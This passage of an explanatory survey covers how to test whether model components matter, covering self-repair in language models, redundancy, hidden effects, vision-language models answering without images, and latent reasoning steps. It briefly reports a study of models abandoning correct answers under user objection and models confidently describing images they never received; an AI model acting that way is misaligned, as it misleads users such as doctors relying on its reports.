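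Luo and colleagues trained the memory parts of an existing robot model on recorded demonstrations, and the trained memory improved the model's predictions but made it worse at controlling the robot. Before training, the prediction loss was almost the same with the right memory (0.658), an empty one (0.655) or one from a different case (0.656). After training, it was lowest with the right memory (0.123), compared with 0.228 for an empty one and 0.148 for one from a different case. But when the trained model controlled the robot, it succeeded 10.2% of the time with its memory and 18.4% with the memory emptied, a difference of 8.2 points (95% interval 4.0 to 12.6). The original model succeeded 39.8% of the time with memory and 41.4% without.

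The researchers suggest the plugin failed because it was trained on short, expert demonstrations, whereas the robot's own attempts were longer and less skilful. They didn't test this explanation.

#### A task that requires memory

Luo and colleagues designed the ChainBench task so that a robot can't succeed reliably without memory. The robot sees which of two drawers holds an object, and later gets one chance to choose the right drawer when both are closed. With memory, its rate of correct choices rose from 53.0% to 100%, and its task completion rate rose from 39.1% to 74.3%. The remaining failures came from the robot's movements.

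Repeating identical instructions on this robot changed the outcome about 27% of the time, which would have hidden all but large effects. To avoid this, the researchers recorded one attempt at each drawer for every case and reused those recordings in every condition. Two conditions that chose the same drawer for the same case therefore always had the same outcome, which is why the success rate with memory exactly equalled the rate when the researchers supplied the correct choice.

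They also repeated the four controls on the memory reader's decisions in 401 cases. The numerical change and the same-fact swap changed no decisions, while the different-fact swap changed all of them, so the decisions here clearly depended on the stored fact.

However, the reader was a fixed script, and the researchers had selected its records. When it had to search a memory that also contained misleading records from similar scenes, its decisions were only 5.7 points more accurate than with no memory, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 12.2. ChainBench therefore shows that the right record can greatly improve a robot's success, but not that a robot can maintain and search its own memory well enough to benefit.

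### An informative null result

A null result is most useful when it rules out an effect that someone had reason to expect. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction in a model's internal state that distinguishes cases where it gives in to a user's objection from cases where it keeps its correct answer. They then removed this direction and measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer on new questions. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions.

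| Model | Questions | Change in wrong reversals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 150 | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-8B | 177 | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 97 | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |

Removing the direction reduced reversals in Qwen-7B but had no significant effect in the other two models. For Llama-8B, the interval excludes a reduction of 4.8 points, the estimate for Qwen-7B, so the intervention is probably less effective there. The interval does include reductions of up to 2 points. Llama-8B also produced repetitive text in 13% of conversations, both with and without the intervention, so the result may not apply to the model in normal use.

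The interval for Qwen-1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so the data are consistent with no effect and also with an effect as large as the one in Qwen-7B. They therefore don't establish Aamir and Bin Adil's conclusion that removing the direction from this model, which they treat as a negative control, has no effect.

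## When removal shows no effect but the component matters

A narrow confidence interval around zero shows that removing one component made little difference, on average, in the cases tested. The component may still matter, because another part of the system may have compensated, effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out, or the test may have included few cases where the component was relevant.

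### Compensation

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running internal state, and the model converts the final state into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. Removing a layer takes away its contribution to a token's logit and may also change what later layers contribute. The *direct effect* is the loss of the layer's own contribution, with all later layers held at their usual outputs. The *total effect* also includes any changes in the later layers' contributions. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers may depend on what the removed layer supplied.

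In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that replacing a layer's output usually lowered the logit of the model's top answer by less than the layer had been contributing to it. This held for most layers of the model they tested, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and for each prompt they replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output from other prompts.

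One reason was that other attention layers contributed more. When the researchers removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, layer 20 contributed much more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The other reason was that late feed-forward layers, which normally push the top answer's logit down, did so less after the removal. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated for its removal. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of causing such backups.

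Later work found the same thing more widely, though less neatly. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models on ordinary text. They measured

self-repair = total change in logit − direct change in logit

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount varied greatly between heads and tokens, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, which rescales the internal state to a standard size before the model computes logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the state, so the rescaling amplifies what remains, even if no other part of the model changes its output.

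*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent backups are components that constantly cancel part of an earlier component's effect. Suppose one component adds 5 to a logit and a later one subtracts 60% of whatever the first one adds, for a net contribution of 2. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 5, as if a backup had switched on and supplied the other 3.

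Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal gradually to tell the two explanations apart. In four models that judged statements true or false, they moved one or two key neurons in steps from their normal value to their value for the opposite answer. The contributions of later units changed roughly linearly, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at other strengths fairly well. Of 81 units, 68 clearly responded to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Counterweights may be less common elsewhere, because the main evidence comes from one task and the researchers picked units linked to words about truth.

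In the counterweight example, 2 is the effect of deleting the component, but not the amount it contributes in normal operation. To expose compensation, the evaluator can remove the component again while freezing the suspected compensators at their outputs from the intact run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this with the three main heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. Removing them lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29. Freezing eight known backup heads as well lowered it by a further 0.57.

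It's best to freeze only the suspected compensators. Freezing every later part leaves just the direct effect, so a component that works entirely through later parts would look useless.

### Redundancy

Suppose an assistant can find a user's name either in its memory or in the conversation, which is still in the prompt.

| Memory | Conversation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Available | 100% |
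| Removed | Available | 100% |
| Available | Removed | 100% |
| Removed | Removed | 0% |

Removing either source alone does not lower performance, so a developer who tested them one at a time might delete both and break the assistant. The interaction between them is the drop from removing both minus the drops from removing each alone, or 100 − 0 − 0 = 100 points.

*Joint ablation*, which removes both sources, reveals the problem. A restoration test also reveals it, by starting from the last row and putting one source back. Restoring the memory raises accuracy from 0% to 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoration has the opposite weakness. If a task needs two parts together, restoring either one alone has no effect, while removing either one does harm. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, generalise this result and recommend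 running both tests. A part is probably redundant if it matters only when restored, and probably depends on another part if it matters only when removed.

Even tiny models can be highly redundant. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers to sort numbers and removed components that had strong training gradients but seemed unimportant. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. In one model, single removals slightly improved accuracy, but joint removal reduced it from 73% to zero. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this overstates the interaction because it compares the joint drop in accuracy with the average single drop instead of the sum of the single drops.

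Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets in all. *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids this search by removing the parts known to do the job, then retesting each remaining part to see whether its effect has grown. This takes two runs per candidate, plus two shared runs. On GPT-2 small, it identified the known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that looked only at the intact model scored 0.665. The paper also proves that measuring parts one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

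The shortcut requires the evaluator to know the main parts already. It can also miss backups that compensate for each other, since removing one would still leave the other. The evaluator needs matched controls as well. In the GPT-2 test, these were other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and removing them did not expose the backups (a score of 0.40).

Evaluators who don't know which components to remove together can sample combinations to test. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into 38,912 simple pieces and trained a second network to predict which pieces were necessary for each input. On average, about 205 were necessary at each token. The researchers wanted the model's output to stay the same when they removed any combination of the unnecessary pieces, fully or partly. Removing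 all of those pieces at once is a weaker test, because two pieces that push the output in opposite directions can cancel out, so that removing both changes nothing even though removing either one alone would change the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues couldn't test every combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces, so they tested random and adversarial ones. Removing random combinations raised the model's prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. To find adversarial combinations, they used gradient ascent to search for the most damaging removals. The divergence from the original model's predictions, which is zero if nothing changes, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. So some combinations matter a great deal, although random sampling gave little sign of it. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that a strong enough search can also exploit interference that would almost never matter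 in practice, and they don't know how much robustness to require.

### Averages that hide an effect

If a component raises a score by 0.3 in one case and lowers it by 0.3 in another, its average effect is zero, but its average absolute effect is 0.3. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) uses the average absolute effect to test whether a model still depends on a feature that its developers tried to remove. For example, a lender might ban the use of an applicant's location but keep commute distance, which depends on location. The test changes the location, updates the commute distance to match, and compares the model's predictions for that applicant before and after the change.

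Taking absolute values doesn't stop effects from cancelling within a single case. Mazhar and Galhotra planted failures in simulated data to see what an overall figure would miss. In one scenario, the unwanted feature had an effect of +0.53 through one channel and −0.50 through another, so the total was about 0.03. An evaluator might accept that total, but a later update to either channel could expose a large effect. The test separates the channels by letting the change pass through one while freezing the others.

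An effect can also be concentrated in a small group. In another scenario, the researchers planted an effect in a group that made up 10% of cases. The average influence was 0.076 over all cases and 0.39 within the group. One method of removing the feature reduced its overall influence by 30% but raised its influence from 0.07 to 0.28 in a group that the feature had barely affected.

With these breakdowns, the test identified the most influential channel in 96.3% of the planted cases and the most affected group in 99.0%. But the evaluator has to specify which features depend on the one under test, and the test does not measure any path left out. Absolute values also need a repeat floor, because random variation between runs inflates them. The evaluator should choose the groups in advance, because if 20 unaffected groups are tested at the 5% level, one will look affected by chance on average.

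### Cases that don't need the component

Removing a component can have little average effect if the component matters on only a few inputs. Suppose a memory raises accuracy by 50 points on the 1% of requests that refer to an earlier session. Its average effect is half a point, which could count as negligible in an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. A random sample of 200 requests also has a 13% chance of containing no such request. Attention heads tend to matter on few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect.

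A component may also store information that matters only later. If an assistant records that a parcel has shipped, along with its tracking number, changing the number won't affect the answer to "Has it shipped?" Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) test for such information in *Hidden APIs in Language Models* by saving a model's internal state before choosing a follow-up task. They then compare states by the model's answers to many follow-up tasks, such as comparing, updating or verifying what it has read.

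An evaluator can build cases that need the component as follows:

1. Choose a fact that should reach the system only through the component, and remove it from every other input.
2. Write the cases in pairs that differ only in that fact and have different right answers. A system without the fact can't get more than half of them right on average.
3. Supply the fact by hand. If the system still fails, the cases are too hard or something else is wrong.

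ChainBench uses a similar design, with two closed drawers. If the system succeeds when someone supplies the fact but succeeds no more than half the time with the component, either the component isn't delivering the fact or the system isn't using it. Success on these cases shows only that the component can help, so the evaluator also needs to know how often such cases arise in normal use.

Easy cases can also hide an effect. A system that is 98% accurate without a component can gain at most 2 percentage points from it. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the right answer's lead in logits. If removing a component lowers m by 2, the probability of the right answer falls from 99.8% to 98.2% on an easy question with m = 6, and from 73.1% to 26.9% on a harder one with m = 1. Removal lowers m equally in both cases but changes only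 the harder question's answer. Ye therefore chose sorting problems of a length where the model got between 20% and 75% right. Measuring the probability of the right answer, as in Huang's copying test, also helps.

### Positive controls

A positive control should affect the output through the same path as the component. Pressing the test button on a fire alarm may show that the siren works, but not that the sensor detects smoke. For a memory, a good control is to insert a record that should clearly change the answer and check that the answer changes.

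The control should also have an effect about as large as the smallest one that matters. Turning off the camera in Shell Game showed that the test could detect a loss of about 20 points, but not that it could detect a loss of four.

If no component of the right kind is known to work, the evaluator can build one. Ma and colleagues trained 16 small models with known internal wiring and tested whether their method could identify it. The method was right about 14. It reported a shared internal state in one of the 12 models that had none, a false positive rate of 8.3% against their tolerance of 5%. Such tests therefore need negative controls as well. Mazhar and Galhotra used models that couldn't respond to the removed feature as negative controls, and their test raised no false alarms when it used the correct causal graph.

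### Before calling a component inert

1. *Check the test.* Confirm that the replacement reached the part that should use it, and that a positive control of a relevant size changed the outcome. Until then, a null result says nothing about the component.
2. *Test ordinary cases.* If the confidence interval lies within the equivalence margin, removing this component alone makes a negligible average difference in cases like these. That may be enough to justify removing an expensive component whose conditions of use won't change, but not a safeguard against rare events.
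3. *Look behind the average.* Count outcome flips against the repeat floor, and examine separate channels and groups chosen in advance. A null result here makes a large hidden effect unlikely in the channels and groups examined, if each has enough cases.
4. *Test cases that need the component*, hard enough to leave room for a change. If removal does harm here, the component was dormant in the earlier test. If the system succeeds with and without the component, the fact is getting in some other way, and the component may be redundant. If it fails both ways but succeeds when someone supplies the fact, the component isn't doing its job in these cases.
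5. *Look for substitutes.* Remove likely substitutes along with the component, restore the component alone, and freeze suspected compensators. An effect at this step points to redundancy or compensation. A null result rules out only the substitutes and combinations tested.
6. *State the conclusion with its limits.* After null results at every step, the evaluator can call the component inert in the conditions and combinations tested. To claim that it has no effect under any condition, the evaluator has to show from the code or weights that no path leads from its output to the outcome.

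## Test results for images and latent reasoning steps

Since late 2025, researchers have run many such tests on the image pathways of vision-language models and on the latent reasoning steps that some models compute before answering. Models often did surprisingly well without real images or real steps. The two cases differ because an image can contain facts that appear nowhere else in the input, while a model computes its latent steps from input it already has.

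### Answering without the image

A vision-language model usually has three parts. An encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, a projection converts these to the format a language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the question. The language model can use the image vectors to answer, but nothing in the design forces it to.

The simplest test is to remove the image and keep the question. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, did this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two of Google's Gemini models (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro), without telling the models that anything was missing. They used three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three biomedical ones (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). For each model and benchmark they calculated

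mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. The benchmarks' averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

The mirage score doesn't correct for random guessing. A model that gets 75% of yes/no questions right with images would have a mirage score of 67% if it guessed randomly without them. VQA-RAD consists of yes/no questions, which may partly explain why medical benchmarks look so bad. Asadi and colleagues also give results for three models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, which can be corrected for guessing. The last column shows the score after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing (25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the others) from both accuracies.

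| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
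| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro's results in two of these rows don't fit the paper's statement that, in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, for example, the model scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points from them. The figures may come from a separate run. Even after the correction, the text accounts for a quarter to nearly two thirds of the models' accuracy above chance, including on MMMU-Pro, whose designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

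### Is the problem in the models or the benchmarks?

The clearest evidence against an image benchmark is a model that scores well on it without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the vision-language models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have relied on patterns in the questions and answer options, so a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

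The mirage score is much weaker evidence against the models. A model that answers correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one, because the text and the image can provide the same information. The table also shows gains of 17 to 40 points from adding images, so the models used them on some questions.

In a further experiment, the researchers removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. With images, the models got 67% to 73% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions right, far above chance, so the images had a large effect. On the remaining MicroVQA questions they got only 15% to 23%, about what guessing would give, possibly because those questions are very hard. The filter also removes questions that a model guessed correctly. Three models guessing at random among five options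 would remove 49% of the questions, so the share removed overstates how many questions are flawed.

The models themselves are also flawed, because they rarely report that an image is missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that didn't exist, such as a request to read a license plate. On average, each model they tested confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. In a medical version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed diseases more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis. If an upload fails in a hospital's software, a doctor could receive a plausible report about a scan that the model never received.

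The wording of a no-image test also affects scores. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks in the table when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Benchmark designers often use such a prompt to find questions that don't need an image, so they will miss some of those questions. The researchers think the model may reason differently when it assumes an image is there, but they did not identify a mechanism.

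### Looking inside for ignored images

A model could still ignore an image it is given, since the training loss may barely penalize this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They labeled a response "mirage-like" if, without the image, the model gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if it instead expressed uncertainty or said that it couldn't answer.

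The topic of a question might reveal its label, so the researchers paired paraphrases of the same question about the same image that had received different labels. Linear probes on the models' main internal state, with the image present, recovered the label in 57% to 75% of cases, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the text of the responses recovered it in 45% to 67%. There seems to be some internal difference, but not a large one.

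Another probe, which used the difference between the internal states with and without the image, did much better, at 71% to 97%. This is not very surprising, because the labels depend partly on how the model responded without the image, and the probe's input included the internal state from that response.

Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize, based on correlations, that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the other, it builds a false internal picture and answers as if it had been shown that picture. If so, removing textual clues from benchmarks and training data would fix only the first kind. It isn't clear that a model giving a "mirage-like" response ignored the image, because a model that uses the image may reach the same answer it would have guessed without it. A direct test would be to edit the image so that the right answer changes, then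 check whether the model's answer changes too.

### Reasoning in vectors

A language model normally converts its final internal vector into a word and then takes that word as its next input. In latent reasoning, the model skips the conversion for a few positions and feeds the vector itself back in. Coconut, an influential method of this type, gradually replaces written reasoning with such vectors during training. A vector could hold more information than a single word can, perhaps even several possible next steps at once, but people can't read the reasoning.

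Visual versions use the vectors as a kind of mental image. Each training question comes with a helper image, often a crop of the relevant part of the original, which developers convert into a few target vectors. These are the *correct steps* for that question. In the first stage of training, the model minimises

loss = word-prediction loss + γ × average distance between its own steps and the correct steps

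where γ sets how much the distance counts. Developers then usually drop the second term and use reinforcement learning to improve the answers.

Viveiros and colleagues tested four models with latent reasoning steps (ILVR, LVR, LanteRn and Monet), including versions of LanteRn and Monet from before and after reinforcement learning. They replaced the steps with steps computed from part of an unrelated image, with random noise, or with zeros, which their test of Monet showed can be misleading. They also tried skipping the steps entirely. The table shows accuracy on VisCoT, a set of questions with known helper images. Most of these models had trained on VisCoT.

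| Steps supplied | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn, before | LanteRn, after | Monet, before | Monet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62% | 73% | 78% | 83% | 76% | 83% |
| From an unrelated image | 64% | 73% | 78% | 82% | 75% | 81% |
| Noise | 61% | 74% | 80% | 82% | 71% | 82% |
| Zeros | 59% | 76% | 79% | 82% | 41% | 85% |
| None | 60% | 78% | 79% | 82% | 78% | 83% |
| Correct steps | 63% | 77% | 79% | 83% | 77% | 86% |

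In every column, at least one uninformative replacement scored no more than a point below the model's own steps. On two other benchmarks, BLINK and V*, at least one replacement always came within two points. Across all three benchmarks, no model did significantly better with its own steps than with every replacement. These comparisons were not equivalence tests, and BLINK and V* supplied only 265 and 191 questions, so they could have missed a modest benefit. VisCoT supplied 3,000 questions, so it was much less likely to miss one.

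The latent reasoning steps seem to have lowered LVR's accuracy. It got 73% of the VisCoT questions right with its own steps and 78% without any, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance with 3,000 questions. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, skipping the steps raised its accuracy from 78.1% to 83.7%.

The strongest evidence of an effect comes from Monet on BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles. Before reinforcement learning, Monet scored 36.3% with its own latent steps and between 29.1% and 31.1% with the replacements. This is weak evidence of useful reasoning, because always choosing the most common option would have scored 38.5%.

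The researchers also measured how much of the models' attention went to the steps, which is a local metric. After LanteRn finished its steps, an average of 0.46% of its attention went to them. The figure rose to 2.23% when the steps were replaced with zeros, so more attention didn't mean more information.

### Bypass and collapse

These results could mean that the models learned to ignore the steps, or that they can use good steps but fail to produce them. The last row of the table supports the first explanation, because even the correct steps rarely helped much. LVR gained four points with the correct steps, but it gained five with no steps.

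Viveiros and colleagues call this the *bypass* problem and attribute it to the training data. If a helper image is a crop of the original, the model can get the same information from the original, in more detail. To test this, they retrained LanteRn with placeholders instead of steps, as an equal-compute control. It scored 79% on new questions, the same as a model that received the correct steps in both training and testing. So the content of the steps did not measurably improve the score, even when it was correct.

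Next they hid the relevant region of each original image but left the helper image intact, so the latent steps were the only source of that information. A model trained this way scored 75% with the correct steps, 59% when zeros or noise replaced them, and 61% with steps from an unrelated image. The model trained with placeholders also scored 59%. The same design can therefore learn to use latent steps when the information isn't available elsewhere. The 75% is below the 79% for unmasked images, probably because compressing a crop into a few vectors loses detail.

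Hiding part of the image is artificial, so the researchers also built a task in which the helper image shows the result of a transformation. The model receives a Tetris-like shape and a rotated copy, and has to pick the option that shows a third shape rotated the same way. The task has 4,000 training puzzles and 400 test puzzles, each with four options.

| Steps supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct steps | 86% |
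| The model's own | 33% |
| From another puzzle's helper image | 30% |
| Noise | 26% |
| Zeros | 25% |
| Placeholders, in a model trained with them | 34% |

The model depended heavily on the correct steps, but its own steps were no better than placeholders. The 86% result is a good positive control because it shows that information can travel from the steps to the answer. It doesn't show that the model can work out the rotation by latent reasoning, because the helper image shows the third shape already rotated, so the correct steps nearly contain the answer.

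The gap between 86% and 33% reflects a second problem, which the paper calls *collapse*. The models produce almost the same steps whatever the question. On VisCoT, the average cosine similarity between a model's steps for different questions was between 0.82 and 0.98. For the correct steps it was between 0.22 and 0.60, except in Monet, where the correct steps were also nearly identical (0.96). For each set of steps a model produced, the researchers also ranked the correct steps for 300 questions by their similarity to that set. The correct steps for the same question were in the top ten only 6% to 10% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance.

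Accumulating errors may be part of the cause. LVR and LanteRn receive the correct steps as input during the first stage of training, but have to build on their own earlier steps when they answer new questions. When the researchers gave LVR the correct first few steps, its later steps came slightly closer to their targets.

Fixing only one of these problems wouldn't be enough. Better steps would help little if the model didn't use them. In the Tetris-like task, a model that had learned to rely on its steps still failed because it couldn't produce good ones.

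### Comparisons with written reasoning

Two other groups also found that changing the latent steps barely affected accuracy, and compared this with the effect of disturbing written reasoning. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced every latent step in Monet with the same fixed vector, on every question. Accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.3% on V* and fell by a point or less on two other benchmarks. They also tested Mirage, a latent-reasoning model unrelated to the paper of that name, on planning routes around obstacles. It scored 77.0% with its own steps, 77.2% with a fixed vector and 76.2% with noise. Values close to zero cut its score to 35.5%, but they also made the model repeat itself, which suggests that they disrupted the model more than they removed information it needed.

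The group then trained a model to describe in words what each helper image would show. When another language model rewrote those descriptions to support a wrong answer, accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. This drop shows that the written steps influenced the answer, but the test is harsher than using a fixed vector because it adds false information.

A model can also depend strongly on a component that improves its accuracy only slightly. A version trained with a single placeholder in place of each description scored 82.7% on V* and 74.1% on HR-Bench-4K, a test of fine visual detail. The version trained with descriptions scored 85.9% and 74.1%. Corrupting the descriptions lowered V* accuracy by 63 points, but training with them raised it by about three points, or six questions out of 191.

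Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, made a fairer comparison by running the same test on latent and written reasoning. They trained four language models with the Coconut method and with written reasoning, then swapped the reasoning between questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Latent: own | Latent: swapped | Answers changed | Written: own | Written: swapped | Answers changed |
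|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% | 62.8% | 43.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.7% | 40.6% | 7.8% | 75.2% | 25.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3% | 69.9% | 11.4% | 75.2% | 37.3% | 62.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4% | 71.0% | 23.1% | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.9% |

Swapping latent steps changed some answers, but telling how many of those changes came from the swap would require knowing how many answers change when the same test is repeated without one. Accuracy barely changed except in Falcon 3, where it fell 3.4 points. However, the models had learned latent reasoning on logic puzzles, and MMLU largely tests knowledge, so the latent steps may have been of little use on MMLU.

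### Having steps and using their content

Some models need latent steps, but the steps don't have to be the right ones. Splitting the total effect into two parts, as Zhang and Emu did for messages between agents, shows this most clearly. The presence effect compares uninformative steps with no steps, and the content effect compares the model's own steps with uninformative ones.

The table applies this to results from Viveiros and colleagues, where the uninformative steps came from unrelated images, and to a chess experiment in Kshirsagar's *The Weight of Silence* (2026). Kshirsagar trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to analyse a position and choose a move, with four latent steps replacing the first two of five written sections. In the chess experiment, the outcome is the percentage of legal moves in 100 positions, and the uninformative steps are an average of real ones.

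| Model and task | Own steps | Uninformative steps | No steps | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet before reinforcement learning, GQA | 70.2 | 69.8 | 33.1 | +36.7 | +0.4 |
| ILVR, V* | 63 | 61 | 46 | +15 | +2 |
| LanteRn before reinforcement learning, GQA | 79.2 | 78.8 | 78.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| LVR, GQA | 78.1 | 76.7 | 83.7 | −7.0 | +1.4 |
| Chess before reinforcement learning | 48 | 48 | 44 | +4 | 0 |
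| Chess after reinforcement learning | 58 | 58 | 57 | +1 | 0 |

Removing Monet's latent reasoning steps on GQA cut accuracy by more than half, but substituting steps from an unrelated image recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Monet had probably learned to rely on having some vectors of the usual kind at that point, so it answered badly without them. An evaluator who ran only the removal test might have wrongly concluded that Monet reasons with these steps.

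The chess model showed the same pattern more mildly. Replacing the latent steps with zeros cut legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it, while random noise of the usual size did no harm. In a repeat with 1,000 positions after reinforcement learning, removing the steps caused a small but significant loss, but Kshirsagar still detected no loss from uninformative steps. The model still wrote out the other three sections of its analysis, which may have compensated for anything missing from the latent ones.

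Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning mainly helps by shaping the model's weights during training. The replacement tests are consistent with this but can't establish it, because they don't show how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without latent steps. The nearest comparison is a model trained with written reasoning and reinforcement learning. 52% of its moves were legal, compared with 61% for the latent model. The two training runs differed in other ways, and with 100 positions a gap of nine points could easily be partly due to chance. A second evaluation of the same latent model gave 58%.

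### Where latent steps matter

The best evidence that latent steps can contribute to a model's answers comes from arithmetic. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained versions of GPT-2 small on two tasks, following links through a graph and solving grade-school arithmetic problems, and then removed the latent steps. They tested Coconut; CODI, which learns latent steps by imitating written reasoning; and a control that followed Coconut's training schedule but used learned placeholders.

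| Model | Graph, with steps | Graph, steps removed | Arithmetic, with steps | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut, mixed training schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Placeholders | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut lost 28 points on arithmetic and almost nothing on graphs. Two other findings suggest that the content of the latent steps mattered on arithmetic, although the Monet result raises the possibility that Coconut only needed steps of some kind. Coconut beat the placeholder model by nine points on arithmetic, even though both had the same number of extra positions and the same training schedule. Aswal and colleagues also gave the models a different problem but restored the internal states from the original problem at the latent steps. On arithmetic, this moved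 Coconut and CODI back towards their original output more than restoring any other part of the input did. On graphs, it had no effect.

A plausible reason is that a small model can solve these graph problems directly from the prompt, but can't do several sums in a row without somewhere to store the intermediate results. Viveiros and colleagues cite similar evidence from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who found that latent steps matter more in mathematics than in logic. Even in arithmetic, latent steps don't always help. Removing them from the mixed-schedule version of Coconut improved its score by eight points, perhaps because it had been trained on examples with fewer of them.

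Readable intermediate results were a poor guide to whether the latent steps affected the answer. Earlier researchers had decoded intermediate sums from CODI's steps and taken them as a sign that the model used the steps as a scratchpad. Aswal and colleagues decoded such sums more often from the placeholder model, which did much worse at arithmetic.

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that latent steps guide the answer. Removing all the steps changed 10.7% of answers, while small edits designed to favour the correct answer changed 21.5% to 24.1%. This shows that the steps can influence the output, but the edits were chosen for their effect on the answer, so they don't show that the steps normally have that much influence.

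Their transplant test comes closer to testing whether the content of the steps matters. Replacing a problem's latent steps with those from another problem changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% for written reasoning. It also changed fewer answers than removing the steps did, which again suggests that having some steps mattered more than having the right ones. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic results from GPT-2 small, where the steps could override the problem in the prompt. Chang and colleagues used models of up to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be able to do more of the arithmetic without the steps. Running the same transplant on one method at several model sizes would show whether this explains the difference.

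## Test results for memory in AI agents

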